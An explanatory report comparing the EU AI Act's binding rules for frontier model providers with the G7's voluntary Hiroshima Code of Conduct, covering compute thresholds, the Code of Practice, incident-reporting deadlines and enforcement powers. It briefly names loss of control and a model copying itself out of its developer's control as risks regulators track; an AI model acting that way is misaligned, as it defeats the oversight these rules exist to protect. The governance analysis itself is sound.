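# The EU AI Act compared with voluntary frontier AI governance in the G7 states

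## What are the two approaches, and which G7 states follow which?

The AI Act is a European Union (EU) law that, among many other things, sets duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models. A European authority can fine those that break it. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of large democracies, has worked on governing such models since 2023, mainly through a voluntary code of conduct for companies. Most G7 members outside the EU take a similar approach at home, relying on company pledges, official guidance, and government institutes that test models with the developers' consent. The two approaches overlap in places, because France, Germany and Italy belong to both the G7 and the EU, and some US states have passed binding laws while the federal government has mostly relied on company pledges.

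### Frontier AI, hard law and soft law

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art, so an older or smaller model can be general-purpose without being frontier AI.

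The most advanced models keep changing, so lawmakers need a test that does not depend on naming them. They have mostly used the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in its strictest class. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore presumed to be in the EU's strictest class but falls outside California's definition of a frontier model.

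Hard law consists of binding rules that a public authority or court can enforce. Soft law covers codes, principles, pledges and guidance that state expectations without legal penalties. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also counts technical standards and certification schemes as soft law, and finds that soft law on AI has developed far faster than hard law and is more plentiful. Hard and soft law are two ends of a range, and a rule's place on it depends on how firmly it obliges, how precise its wording is, and whether an outside body has the job of interpreting and applying it. A rule can be hard in one respect and soft in another. For example, Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that carries no penalties, while a voluntary code can contain pages of exact instructions.

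Statements of principle are near the soft end. One example is the Recommendation on AI, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, adopted in 2019. All 38 OECD members and eight other states have signed it. It is addressed to governments, and *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a political commitment to make best efforts, with no legal force.

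A pledge is more specific because a named company makes it. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with firms from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. However, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), a critical assessment of AI governance, concludes that developers revise such commitments unilaterally and that no institution can compel them to modify, delay or withdraw a model.

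Public reporting makes a code somewhat harder to ignore. The G7's Hiroshima Code of Conduct of October 2023 lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Since February 2025, those organisations have been able to report how they apply it through an OECD questionnaire. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare them, but a company that never answers faces no penalty. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that 31 organisations' answers to the current version of the questionnaire went online on 2 October 2026.

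The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding under the AI Act. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it meets those duties, while one that refuses to sign must show this some other way.

The strictest form of regulation is a statute with fines, such as the AI Act. California's SB 53 is narrower. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models. However, the law gives the state no say over whether a company may release one.

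A document's legal form is a poor guide to its force. Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of those areas. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Their sample includes Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or Italy, and it stops at the end of July 2026.

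### What the G7 is, and what it can do

The G7 members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU has taken full part since 1981 as a "nonenumerated" member, meaning it doesn't count as an eighth state. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent it. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that the group has no charter or secretariat and that the country holding the yearly presidency sets the agenda. France has the presidency in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027. The EU never holds it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the G7 (Group of Seven)*.

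B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, describes the G7 as a group without formal powers that mainly coordinates policy and exchanges views, so it cannot legislate. Its texts commit governments politically, and in practice they often lead to work by officials. In a G7 (2026) statement from the June summit in Evian, France, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to take up the rapid advance of frontier models. In October the digital ministers discussed a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which is now split among digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign-policy channels. 春夏冬 reports that the chair's statement left that group as an option, with no decision to create it.

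The same governments have also begun to bind themselves by treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed it. According to Golpayegani and colleagues, no signatory had ratified it by March 2026, so it did not yet bind anyone.

The AI Act is binding in France, Germany and Italy because it is a Regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state and needs no national law to put it into effect. It binds private companies as well as governments. A company that offers a model in any of these three countries must comply, whatever that country's government endorses at a G7 meeting. The Act also covers developers based abroad, so a Californian company that places a model on the EU market has the same duties as a French one.

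These three states can endorse G7 texts without breaching any obligation, since a company can report voluntarily to the OECD and also obey the Act. The G7's digital ministers, meeting in Paris in May 2026, praised the revised Hiroshima reporting framework and spoke of a "pro-innovation approach" to AI risks. Their declaration (G7, 2026) came out under a French presidency, nearly two years after the AI Act became law in France.

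France has also backed tougher language in another forum. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) records a pledge of 9 November in which governments and companies commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. France and Canada were the only G7 states listed as signatories that day. Ten companies had signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

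### How the AI Act sorts risk

EU officials call the Act "risk-based", meaning that duties grow with the harm an AI system could do in a particular use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, sets out four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, and the ninth, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, followed in December 2026. High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy duties. They include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety components in transport. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent, so that people know, for instance, when they are talking to a machine. All other systems count as minimal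 risk.

These levels suit a product with a known purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, since the same model may sort job applications in one office and answer chemistry questions in another. It develops its capabilities, including dangerous ones, during training, and every system built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues add that nobody can identify these capabilities by examining a single application.

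The Act has a separate track for general-purpose models, which applies to "providers", the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market. All providers have some basic duties, with exemptions for certain open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, have further safety and security duties. A model is presumed to be in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office, a body inside the European Commission, supervises the model track, while national authorities handle most of the rules for AI systems. The model track is the relevant part for frontier AI, although a developer that also sells an AI system, such as a recruitment tool, can come under both the model track and the system rules.

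### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

The dates for the Hiroshima process up to March 2026 come from *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

- **May 2023:** G7 leaders launch the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan.
- **July 2023:** The White House secures voluntary safety commitments from leading US developers.
- **October 2023:** G7 leaders agree the Hiroshima principles and Code of Conduct.
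- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **February 2025:** The AI Act's first bans take effect, and the OECD opens the Hiroshima reporting framework.
- **July 2025:** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears.
- **August 2025:** The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
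- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53.
- **March 2026:** Countries that support the Hiroshima process announce an action plan in Tokyo.
- **June 2026:** G7 leaders discuss frontier AI in Evian, days after a US government order leads Anthropic to shut off its two newest models.
- **August 2026:** The AI Office gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- **October 2026:** G7 digital ministers consider a high-level group on frontier AI.
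- **November 2026:** France and Canada sign the Paris declaration on AI safety and security.
- **December 2026:** The AI Act's ninth ban takes effect.

### Where each member stands

The table shows the main instrument aimed at frontier developers in each place. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all differ from one another. Canada fell back on a voluntary code after its AI bill stalled, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* describes. The United Kingdom relies heavily on its AI Security Institute, which tests models. In October 2026 the two governments agreed to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Schwab and colleagues report that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

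| G7 participant | Main instrument for frontier AI | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with the Code of Practice as one way to comply | Yes | AI Office |
| France | AI Act | Yes, directly | AI Office |
| Germany | AI Act | Yes, directly | AI Office |
| Italy | AI Act | Yes, directly | AI Office |
| Japan | AI law of 2025 and voluntary guidelines | The law expects cooperation but has no penalties | No authority can fine |
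| United Kingdom | Testing by the AI Security Institute, with developers' consent | No | No one |
| Canada | Voluntary code of conduct | No | No one |
| United States | Federal: company commitments. States: laws such as California's SB 53 | Federal: no. California: yes | Federal: no one. California: the state attorney general |

Companies are still subject to the law where the table has a "no", because privacy, consumer and financial rules apply to what people do with a model. Much of the binding law that Schwab and colleagues found works this way, through regulators that existed before general-purpose AI.

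A government without a frontier AI statute can still compel a developer to withdraw a model. The US has no such federal statute, but on 13 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was closing access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time, four days after their launch. The company said the US government, citing security, had demanded that foreigners have no access to them. This disproved the claim, made about two months earlier, that no institution can make a developer withdraw a model. B.T. reports that the G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to let other countries use advanced American models. European leaders had come to Evian wanting checks on American dominance (Associated Press, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, 2026).

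## What does the AI Act require of companies that build frontier models?

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, inform the developers who build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Providers do not need permission to release a model. The AI Office can check their work afterwards, and the European Commission can fine them or have a model taken off the market.

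### Who counts as a provider

The Act's definitions determine which companies have these duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives them in full. A provider can be a company, a person or a public body, and it can have someone else develop the model, as long as it places the model on the market under its own name or trademark. A company that gives its model away is still a provider. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

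Article 54 also requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). The representative holds a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations, which gives the AI Office someone within the EU to deal with.

According to the European Commission's guidelines, the rules also apply to models that a company builds into an AI system. They apply to models used internally if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

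### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The legal definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

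High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the level that counts as high-impact rises as the best models improve.

Under Article 51, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

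A common rule of thumb estimates the training computation of a language model:

computation in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations while the model makes its prediction and roughly four more while the training algorithm calculates how to adjust the parameters, which gives the factor of six.

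Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the estimate doubles to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so a model just below it can cross it with further training. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring its total to 1.02 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold. The formula is only an estimate. For models that use just a fraction of their parameters for each token, the calculation should count only the active ones.

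Computation is a practical test because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it does not depend on the choice of benchmark. It was also a fair proxy for the frontier when the law was new. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

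A fixed computation threshold becomes less reliable as better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. It can miss a capable model that took little computation to train, or cover one that used a lot but is no longer near the frontier. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when such advances make it necessary. The version of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still has the original figure.

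### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact test, or of learning that it will. A developer that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can know long before the model is finished that it will meet the test, so the deadline may pass months before any release.

The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it learns about it in some other way.

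The Commission can also designate a model that is below 10^25 FLOP. It may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The criteria are in Annex XIII. A recital to the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, gives examples:

- the quality or size of the training data
- the number of business users and end users
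- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it can use

The Commission weighs these factors together, so the 100-billion-parameter model in the example above could enter the class if it had a very large number of users, operated with little supervision and had access to powerful tools.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated as having systemic risk can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the decision, and must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

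### What each kind of provider must do

The duties depend on whether the model poses systemic risk and whether it is open-source. To qualify for the open-source exception, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use.

| Duty | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Other model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
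|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for downstream developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
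| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The requirements in the upper half of the table come from Article 53. The technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and include the evaluation results. The provider can keep the documentation confidential, but must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.

Downstream developers are companies that build AI systems on top of a model, such as a firm that turns a language model into a recruitment tool. They have their own duties under the Act but may be unable to examine the model themselves. The provider must therefore give them enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with the law, though the provider may still protect its trade secrets.

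Providers need a copyright policy, mainly to find and respect opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. EU law generally lets developers copy text and images they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following the AI Office's template. The summary is the only one of the four documents that Article 53 requires them to make public.

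Article 55 sets out the added duties for models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

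Article 55 is written in general terms. It does not specify which tests a provider must run, what level of risk is too high, or how many days a provider has to report an incident. This would make it hard for a regulator to prove a breach and for a company to know when it had done enough. The Code of Practice supplies most of the missing detail.

### The three chapters of the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and it appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The transparency chapter has a form where providers can record the information Article 53 requires. The copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy. Both are open to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter, by far the most demanding,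 is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety framework explaining how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework must include estimates of when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy.

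The signatory next identifies the risks to examine. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for other systemic risks its model could pose, and write scenarios for how each might cause harm.

For each risk, the company gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The tests must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and can include "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. The estimate can be a number, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

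Signatories start testing a model before it is complete, running lighter evaluations at set points that they can define by time, training computation or stage of development. They carry out a full assessment before release and continue monitoring afterwards. As part of this monitoring, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they can usually delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

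The company decides whether to go ahead by using "risk tiers", which are measurable levels defined mainly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. The company must add a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may get around its safeguards. It can continue only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again.

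The Code leaves the choice of tiers to the company. Two signatories could choose different tiers and both follow the Code, provided each justified its choice. This makes sense where the science is unsettled, and the Code's preamble describes the best methods as "an evolving challenge". Leaving the choice to companies also means that a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model is the first to judge whether it is safe. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but only after reading and understanding the company's evidence.

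Much of this evidence goes into a "model report", which the company must normally send to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

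A company must update its model report when something undermines the case that the model is safe, such as a new capability or a serious incident. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before the change reaches the market. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

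The remaining commitments cover safeguards, security and management. A signatory must choose safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, such as filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests and releasing the model to vetted users first. It must also set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download. The company must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level from the board to the engineering teams, and must not retaliate against staff who take concerns to the authorities. Smaller companies can meet some commitments in a simpler way.

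Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself out of the company's control. It sets a deadline for each kind of event.

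| What the model was involved in | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the event. If a cyberattack permanently disables part of a power grid on 1 March and the developer learns on 20 March that the attackers used its model, the first report is due by 22 March. The company cannot wait for proof, because a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the disruption, even indirectly, is enough. The Code allows later reporting only in exceptional circumstances.

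The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are precise, but the events that trigger them are less precisely defined. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the reporting criteria among the questions the Code leaves open. Companies may disagree, for instance, about how much a model has to contribute to an attack before it has "indirectly" led to the damage.

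### What signing the Code changes in law

Signing the Code adds no new legal duties. Article 53 binds every provider, and Article 55 binds providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they sign. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance through "alternative adequate means", which the Commission assesses. A company that signs only part of the Code must do the same for the rest. For example, xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

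Following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with the Act. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal blog post, points out that signatories also get no "presumption of conformity", which would mean that the law treats a company as compliant unless someone proves otherwise. The Act reserves this presumption for companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

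The benefits of signing the Code are mostly practical. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail.

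Signing the Code can also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The article does not list a breach of the Code as a separate ground for a fine. The Commission would have to find that the company broke the Act, for example because ignoring the Code's testing commitments left its evaluations below the standard in Article 55.

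### When the duties and powers apply

The rules took effect in stages, and the date that matters is when a model first went on the EU market.

| Model first placed on the EU market | Duties apply from | AI Office can enforce from |
|---|---|---|
| On or after 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, or release if later | 2 August 2026 |
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |

A model released in September 2025 had to comply immediately, although the AI Office had no formal powers over its provider for almost a year. One released in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment that postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, did not change these dates.

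### The powers of the AI Office and the Commission

Under Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the model rules and entrusts the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, national regulators enforce the rules. Christoph argues that central enforcement avoids the delays and inconsistency that resulted.

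The Commission's lightest formal power is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand. Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office has described less formal "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step.

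If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can also demand access to the model, including its source code, through an application programming interface (API), the connection that software uses to reach a model, or by other means.

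*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) considerably strengthens the European Commission's power to access models for evaluation. Access can extend to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can match any level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to learn which tests the Commission is running and prepare its model for them.

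Under Article 93, the Commission can request action. The article separates three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation, copyright and representatives
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item does not include Article 55, so the Commission must have an evaluation of the model before it can use this route to make a provider reduce a systemic risk. The same condition is not explicitly attached to restricting or withdrawing a model, although every measure must be "necessary and appropriate". During a structured dialogue, a company can also offer its own plan for reducing a risk. The Commission may then make that plan binding and close the matter.

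Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined. Under Article 101, a provider can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, ignores a requested measure, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

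The two limits are equal at a turnover of 500 million euros. Below that, the maximum fine is 15 million euros, which could be a very large share of a young company's revenue. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than 9 billion euros. Christoph also gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the same maximum to all four grounds for a fine.

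Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The Implementing Regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Investigative steps restart that period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

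The AI Act has no licensing system, but in urgent cases the Commission can stop a model from going on the market. It can order this and other interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the provider has broken the law.

### What Article 2 excludes

Two exclusions limit how early the Act applies to a model. Article 2(6), in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if scientific research and development is the only reason for developing them and putting them into service. Because research and development must be the sole purpose, a model that a university builds only to study how language models learn can qualify, but one that a company uses for research and also sells cannot.

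Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company can rely on this exclusion even if it intends to sell the model later, but the exclusion ends once the model is on the market or in service. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, and product-oriented research should benefit too.

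The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions," so a developer cannot avoid the Act by calling a trial outside the laboratory a test. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to work that the exclusion covers.

The Act defines "put into service" only for AI systems, as supplying a system for first use to the organisation that will operate it, or for the provider's own use in the EU. Both exclusions also use the phrase for models. Without a definition for general-purpose models, it is unclear when a company's use of an unreleased model stops being development and counts as putting the model into service.

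Article 2(8) is also hard to reconcile with duties that begin before release. A provider may have to notify the Commission while it is still training a model, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from "development". One way to resolve this tension is to read the Act as requiring a company to account for how it developed a model only if it brings that model to the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office could examine the earlier development of a released model but would have much weaker grounds to intervene before release.

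## What has the G7 agreed, and what does it ask of companies?

The G7's guiding principles and voluntary Code of Conduct, both from October 2023, call on organisations that develop advanced AI to test their systems, respond to incidents, protect their models from theft and publish information about them. The OECD publishes companies' own accounts of how they apply the Code but does not check whether they are true. Since then, the G7's main AI statements have focused more on getting businesses to use AI than on its dangers.

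### The principles and the Code of Conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* sets out 11 principles, each with a short explanation. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns these into actions and explains them at greater length. For example, both documents call for testing, but only the Code lists the dangers testers should look for.

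In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers completed the package. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extends the 11 principles, where relevant, to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI, and adds a twelfth on responsible use and digital literacy. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) lists four parts of the package: the principles, the Code, an OECD report on generative AI, and joint projects.

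The G7 wrote the Code as a stopgap for companies to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Each jurisdiction may carry out the actions in its own way. The EU, which was still negotiating the AI Act, could therefore support the same text as governments that had no plans for such a law.

| Subject | Actions | What companies should do |
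|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | 1, 2 | Find and reduce risks before release; watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse afterwards |
| Openness | 3, 4, 5 | Publish what systems can and cannot do; share information on risks and incidents; disclose risk management policies |
| Security and labelling | 6, 7 | Protect models against outsiders and insiders; help people recognise AI-generated content |
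| Research, public benefit and standards | 8, 9, 10 | Invest in safety research; work on problems such as climate and health; help write technical standards |
| Data | 11 | Manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some of the actions are fairly concrete. Under action 6, companies should keep model weights (the parameters) in a secure environment with limited access and run a programme to detect insider threats. Under action 3, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, including details of their safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). As written, this calls for more public disclosure than the EU's Code of Practice requires.

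### How much the wording leaves to the company

Action 1, on risk evaluation, has the most detailed text in the Code. Companies should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, and test at "several checkpoints", particularly before release. The risks to consider include:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- interference with critical infrastructure
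- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and violations of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

The list overlaps heavily with the four risks that every signatory of the EU's code must examine, and is broader in places. However, companies only "commit to devote attention" to the risks on the G7 list "as appropriate". Testing should ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", but the G7 Code doesn't define that term or specify any test, or any result that should stop a release. Its introduction says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, but each company decides whether its own system does.

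Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous pathogen. A signatory of the EU's code would have to judge that result against measurable risk tiers it had chosen and explain its decision to the AI Office. A company following the Hiroshima Code could decide that a new filter reduced the risk to a reasonable level and release the model. It should then publish details of the evaluation, but it would not have to submit them to any authority.

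The Code's wording on incidents is even looser. Action 2 asks companies to identify and mitigate incidents after release "where appropriate", and encourages them to keep "appropriate documentation". Under action 4, they should "work towards" reporting incidents and share relevant information with public authorities "as appropriate", while safeguarding intellectual property. The Code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or name an authority to receive the report.

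The EU's code sets a two-day deadline for reporting an attack that permanently disables part of a power grid. After the same attack, a developer following the Hiroshima Code would decide for itself whether to tell a government, which one, and when.

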